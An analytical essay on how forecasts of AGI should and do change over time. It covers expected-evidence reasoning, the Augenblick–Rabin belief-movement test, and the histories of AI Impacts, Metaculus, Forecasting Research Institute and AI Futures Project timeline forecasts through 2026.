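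The forecaster with three theories is an example. After three successes, her forecast is 31%. AI has an 84% chance of passing the next test, which would raise her forecast by about one point, and a 16% chance of failing, which would lower it by about six. She can be fairly sure that her forecast will go up next time, but she shouldn't raise it now, because the larger but less likely fall offsets the likely rise.

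In Lewis's example, Emmanuel Macron was a 60% favourite in January to win the 2022 French presidential election. If he was going to win, most of the news before the vote would probably be good for him, so good news was more likely than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. Those figures average 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad. Such a forecast would often climb steadily, even though it was right at each step.

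Carlsmith agrees that predictable updates can be rational. He borrows an example from Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI. Suppose you are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so you put your chance of dying at 8%. After one mile you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. Otherwise it will fall to zero. You should expect to become more afraid even though you think you will survive.

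A forecast of AGI could have the same shape. Someone might expect AI to keep passing tests for a few years, and think that people will find out only later whether it can do whole jobs. Her forecast would probably creep up before it fell. But the waterfall justifies a rise from 8% to 10%, not to 50%.

The direction in which a forecast is likely to drift also depends on where it starts. Macron's chances tended to drift up because he was the favourite. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance should usually expect to drift down, because by her own estimate there is an 80% chance that she will end at zero. The forecaster with three theories expects this too. Before the first test, she has a 76% chance of ending up near 16% and a 24% chance of ending up near 33%. Predictable drift is therefore a good defence for a sceptic whose forecast keeps falling. It is a weaker defence if his forecast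 keeps rising, because he then has to appeal to something like the waterfall or admit that the evidence has surprised him.

Forecasts of dates follow slightly different rules, because a median date can have an expected direction of change even when the forecaster does everything right. Suppose you give AGI a 70% chance of arriving in 2033 and a 30% chance of arriving in 2063. The average is 2042. If you will soon find out which date is right, there is a 70% chance that your average moves nine years earlier and a 30% chance that it moves 21 years later, so the expected change is zero, as it should be. But many forecasters publish a median, and yours is 2033, which will either stay the same or move thirty years later.

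### When to jump to the end

The essay *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues that people who gradually come to take AI risk more seriously should not always jump to the end of that trend, even if their friends tell them to. Suppose someone believes that AI will cause a disaster unless researchers find a way to make it safe, and that they could find one at any time. Her worry should rise slightly with each year that passes without a solution, and fall a long way if one appears. Jumping to certainty of disaster would ignore the chance of a solution.

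The advice is better when the forecaster's doubts rested on one particular obstacle. If AI gets past it, she should drop those doubts without waiting for more results. François Chollet did something like this when models like o3 led him to halve his estimate of the time until AGI.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that a steady trend can also mean you have moved too far. Suppose people you respect announce, one after another, that they have started to believe something. They may all have seen the same piece of evidence. Each announcement should move you a little, but if you count them as independent, you will overshoot. You should then go back part of the way, because extending the trend would make your mistake worse. This is how the forecaster with three theories could end up at 76% instead of 33%. Ten successes from the same training method could mislead you in the same way, because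 they are not fully independent evidence either.

The trend in someone's forecasts doesn't by itself show whether they have updated too slowly, too fast or at the right speed. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for slowness in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. If the crowd were slow, a rise one day should tend to be followed by another the next. On most questions, a rise tended to be followed by a fall, probably because the forecasts were noisy. The questions with the most forecasts showed slight momentum over one day and none over two. This is mildly reassuring about Metaculus, but it is weak evidence about AGI forecasts, where any slowness would probably last for years.

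Being ahead of the crowd isn't good evidence of skill, either. Lewis imagines ten events that a well-informed crowd puts at 90%. One person says 99% for all of them, and nine happen. The crowd has moved towards him nine times out of ten, but his Brier score, which measures squared error (lower is better), is 0.196, while the crowd's is 0.180. Compared with the crowd, his one miss adds more to his score than the nine hits take off. Somebody who expected rapid AI progress in 2020 and has watched others come round may have had real insight, or may have been overconfident in a direction that happened to be right. You would need their forecasts on many other questions to tell.

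### Testing a forecaster's record

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out a way to test such a record without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. The idea is that people should change their minds only as much as they learn, so someone who keeps making large changes without becoming surer is probably overreacting.

The two economists measure the uncertainty in a credence *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the credence and adding the squares. For anyone who updates correctly, total movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

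They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. You start with a 25% credence that both will be heads, so your uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, you drop to 0% and stay there, which is a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, you go to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, which is a movement of 1/16 + 4/16, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

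The proof is short. Say your credence is *p* now and *q* after the next piece of evidence. Subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement:

(q − p)<sup>2</sup> − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, *q* is equal to *p* on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average. (It is always zero when *p* is 50%, so the test can't detect any mistake that someone makes from there.)

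Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% for AGI by 2040 and climbs one point at a time until it arrives and she reaches 100%. On average, her movement should be 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Eighty steps of one point come to only 0.008, a twentieth of that. She seems to update far too slowly, but the test can't prove that she does. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, and who could make one on any of many days. If he never does, a perfect forecaster's credence rises in tiny steps all the way to 100%. A perfect forecaster who starts at 20% will see this happen one time in five.

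The test can show that a forecaster changes her mind too much, even if she has forecast only one question. By the test's formula, a good forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.2. She would have to swing between 10% and 40% about 25 times to reach that. The true limit is probably lower, but few people's forecasts of AGI will ever fail the test.

Most published forecasts of AGI don't allow even this much. If a forecaster gives only an expected date, changes to that date can't show that she is irrational, however large they are. Her date might swing by ten years every month because she thinks the possible dates are spread over centuries. To test her, you would also need to know how uncertain she said she was each time.

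The test also passes people who ignore evidence, and this gap matters more for the argument about sceptics. Someone who ignores a piece of evidence has the same forecasting record as someone who never saw it. If he stays at 20% through ten AI successes, his forecast shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so the two match. People who accuse him of dismissing everything have to argue about the successes themselves, because they can't show it from his forecasts alone.

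The test needs many questions to be useful. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who overreact moderately to every piece of evidence. The test detected the overreaction 10% of the time when they had answered 10 questions, and 62% of the time when they had answered 100. Underreaction was about as hard to detect.

They then applied it to 3,408 volunteers who had made almost 600,000 forecasts about world events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers changed their forecasts 20% more than they should have, given what they learned. The usual complaint is that forecasters change their forecasts too little. Those who overreacted in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, so it seems to be a habit. The questions were about politics, though, and people may behave differently when the answer is decades away.

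*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. If the same is true of AI, a forecaster who follows every new test score will probably revise her forecast too much after most of them. She is more likely to revise it too little after an experiment that could show whether the scores carry over to anything else.

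## How forecasts have moved since 2022

Most published forecasts of the full capability have moved earlier since 2022, some by more than a decade. But one well-known forecast moved later during a year when AI test scores rose steeply.

The longest record comes from surveys of AI researchers, most recently *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

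Metaculus has two questions about AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is about a single system that can pass a short list of tests, including school mathematics and an old video game. The harder one is about "general AI", which must also assemble a model car from instructions and pass for human while people try to expose it as a machine, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

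The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, expects AGI. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

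*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives dates for a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecasters | When they answered | How many | Ability | Even chance by |
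|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | 2016 | 352 | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | June–August 2022 | 738 | Same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | 2,778 | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | Same | 2042 |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | about 1,800 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | about 1,900 | General AI | November 2030 |
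| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | at least 264, with the superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | as above | Same | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 3 | Automated coder | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |

These dates are for different abilities, so someone could consistently expect an automated coder by 2029 and AGI by 2050. The changes within each group's forecasts are more informative than the differences between groups.

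### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 the researchers thought high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought it was 18 years away. The predicted date moved earlier by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve years in the next fourteen months, and by another five in the fourteen months after that.

Some of the twelve-year shift in forecasts may be due to who was surveyed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered people who had published at two big conferences, and the 2023 survey expanded this to six conferences and journals. The 2024 survey also used six, so the last five years of that shift in forecasts are harder to explain by who was surveyed.

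AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey, got only 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new models first, are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. The results were not published until September 2026, and they include no reaction to events in 2025 or 2026.

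As in the 2016 survey that Yudkowsky cited, the researchers gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task. Their date for occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates for occupations shouldn't be later. But the dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and the wording of the questions can't explain those moves because it stayed the same.

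News coverage might explain part of the change. AI Impacts called the gap between the 2022 and 2023 surveys "an eventful fourteen months", in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly better than earlier models, but ChatGPT was closely related to models that programmers could already use in the summer of 2022. A researcher who had tried those models carefully had little to learn from ChatGPT except how popular it would be. Still, many researchers may have been surprised by progress they already expected, as Joe Carlsmith was. Publicity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the date moved another five years by December 2024 without another launch as famous as ChatGPT's.

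### The Metaculus date that moved later

Here is how the two Metaculus dates changed:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | Months away | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. A sceptic might conclude from this that forecasters had learned to ignore test scores, or even that the scores had made them less confident.

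But eleven months had passed, so the forecaster with the 20-sided die would also have moved her date eleven months later. The wait forecast on Metaculus grew by only five months, from 20 to 25, and four of those came in September and October 2025. From then until July, the date moved later by about one month each month.

Other forecasters also moved their dates later in 2025, including Redwood Research, which had hoped for faster progress that year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracked several individual forecasters and found that only one, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier in 2025. All of those who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The Metaculus date is odd because it didn't move earlier again in the first half of 2026, when those forecasters' dates did.

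The most likely reason is in the question's small print. One "unified" system has to pass all the tests, which include these:

- It must do well enough in a Turing test, where it tries to pass for human, to win the silver medal of a contest called the Loebner Prize.
- It must score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam, after training on fewer than ten past papers.
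- It must learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A record score in programming or research mathematics does almost nothing to meet these conditions. Some are also hard to meet for reasons unrelated to ability. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so on a strict reading even a perfect score wouldn't count. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and Metaculus marked its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as ambiguous.

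One trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* explained that he was betting against it because the resolution criteria included *Montezuma's Revenge* and required a unified system. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which asks about learning the game in half an hour, also moved their date later, from June 2025 to April 2026, though there were only about 60 of them.

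The harder question, about general AI, provides better evidence. Between October 2025 and July 2026, its forecast date moved about eight months earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved ten months later. Metaculus users seem to have thought AI overall was progressing faster, but doubted that anyone would soon meet the particular conditions of the easier question. If they had lost confidence in AI, both dates should have moved later. This interpretation isn't certain, because the two questions drew overlapping but not identical groups of forecasters.

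A change in the question could have had the same effect. The main wording, which asks about a "single unified software system", was the same in March 2023 (Metaculus, 2023) as in 2025 and 2026, but Metaculus might have changed how strictly it meant to apply the conditions.

The forecasters' own explanations don't help much. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" and vote on them. In October 2025, the most popular factor on the question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, marked as making weakly general AI arrive earlier. The second most popular was an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, presumably a joke about Hitler. Serious suggestions, such as delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, had one vote or none.

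By 26 October 2026 the move had reversed, and Metaculus users expected weakly general AI almost a year earlier than they had in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra had learned to play most of the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions. This task is closer to playing *Montezuma's Revenge* than any mathematics test is, so the result may have moved the date, though no record shows that it did.

In the October forecast, users also put a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Either many of them hadn't revisited their forecasts for a while, or they thought an existing system already qualified and nobody had checked. A date that mixes old and new forecasts is a poor measure of how people react to a few months of news.

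The forecast date for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within about a year, as The Decoder reported when ChatGPT was still new. In October 2026 it was November 2030. The forecast therefore moved by more than 25 years in about one year, then by only about one year in the next three or so, although AI improved greatly over that time.

If Metaculus users in 2023 already expected most of that improvement, they had little reason to change their date when it came. They might instead have overreacted to ChatGPT and then been lucky that progress was fast enough to justify their date, and we can't tell which happened from the dates alone.

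### Forecasts built from trends

Lifland and colleagues explain in more detail than most forecasters what would change their dates. Some of them had helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known story about AI overtaking people. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for the story because it was their single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the story.

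The group used to rely on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a chosen level. An 80% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. (The model itself may need only minutes.)

It is hard to turn a time horizon into a date for an automated coder, because nobody knows how long a horizon such a system needs. Lifland and colleagues weren't even sure that a finite one would be enough. They now prefer to estimate "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

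months to go = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20 for an automated coder:

5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19 / 1) = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. He expects the growth to speed up somewhat, and his overall median is six months earlier.

The evidence about today's uplift is poor. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a recent study, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in a company survey, which is probably too high. The formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4. Changing the doubling time from 5 months to 10 has a bigger effect, and moves the date to early 2030.

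A forecast like this can respond to evidence long before the automated coder arrives. If uplift were still 2 in January 2027, the formula would give October 2028 instead of May, and Kokotajlo would probably have to lengthen the doubling time as well. But the forecast works only if uplift keeps growing in the same way until it reaches 20. Someone who thinks the last parts of an engineer's job need an ability that AI lacks would reject that assumption, and measuring an uplift of 2 or 4 could not prove them wrong.

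The group also tried basing its forecast on AI companies' revenue. It was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates, and found this "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is less impressive because the same three authors chose the assumptions for each forecast, and all three methods extend recent growth in the same industry.

Lifland and colleagues' forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible. A long pause in development could therefore make the Metaculus dates later without giving Lifland and colleagues a reason to change theirs.

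The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have moved much less. The institute has reported a change only for AI's expected impact by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10 invented by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8 and farming is a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among those who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

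The panel's date for AGI is also later than it looks. The experts' 2050 is their median if AGI comes before 2100, and they give that an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives roughly:

0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050

They put the chance at 75% by 2065 under the same condition, which implies an even chance overall by about 2057.

### Abilities that have since arrived

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but people have also forecast lesser abilities that AI now has.

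In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests. The best score at the time on MATH, the set of competition problems that Matthew Barnett later bet on, was about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50%. They also expected 57% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and AI scored 67.5%. But AI improved more slowly than they expected at recognising images deliberately altered to fool it.

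*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, from 2021, found weak evidence that Metaculus users had made the opposite mistake, expecting more progress than there had been. So forecasters haven't always underestimated AI, though since then they have often underestimated how well it would do on written tests.

The latest example is METR's 80% time horizon. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than 80% of the rise the experts had expected by December had appeared in under three weeks. (The model already existed when the survey opened, so the progress itself wasn't that sudden.)

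Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's average for 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days, though for the closely related 50% horizon. The experts seem to have extended the older, slower trend.

The experts' longer forecast was even more cautious. They gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. At seven months per doubling, a model would get from 3.1 hours to 8 by early 2027, so the experts either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or hadn't compared their answers to the two questions. It may be hard to find out who was right, because METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models had already reached about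 that length at a 50% success rate.

AI has recently become good at forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published by Telling the Future, reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Its writer, who works with a company that sells AI forecasts, had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't yet compete. "Level" means that the test couldn't detect a difference, but Cowen's forecast was still much closer than Silver's.

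AI abilities short of AGI have surprised people often enough that a forecaster should probably expect the next test score to be higher than her first guess. It is less clear that she should also expect AGI sooner, since the surprises may have come from misjudging the tests, as Barnett did with MATH.

Skill at predicting test scores may not help much with predicting AGI. Benchmark forecasters find out within a year or two how wrong they were and can do better next time, which isn't possible with AGI. Even if they could predict every time horizon exactly, they would still have to decide which one meant that AGI had arrived.

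Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. They did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Their good record on ordinary questions was a poor guide to how they did on conditional ones, although both were about the same sort of events. The researchers expect them to improve gradually on conditional questions.

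### Waiting for a result

The long-range forecasts include some predictions about the next few years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey, put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 at 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, that result will be consistent with both the survey's forecast and a forecast of 1%. Telling which was more accurate would take the results of many similar forecasts, but AGI's arrival is a single event.

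People may also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published research on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. That definition is much easier to satisfy than AI Impacts', so the survey doesn't show that researchers have moved their dates again since 2024.

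In the same survey, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. About 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have thought that AGI needs a breakthrough but isn't far off.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids arguments about the definition of AGI by asking when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. This question will eventually have a clear answer, but panellists must also predict their colleagues' opinions. A panellist who believed that AGI had arrived last month might still answer 2040 if she thought her colleagues would take that long to agree.
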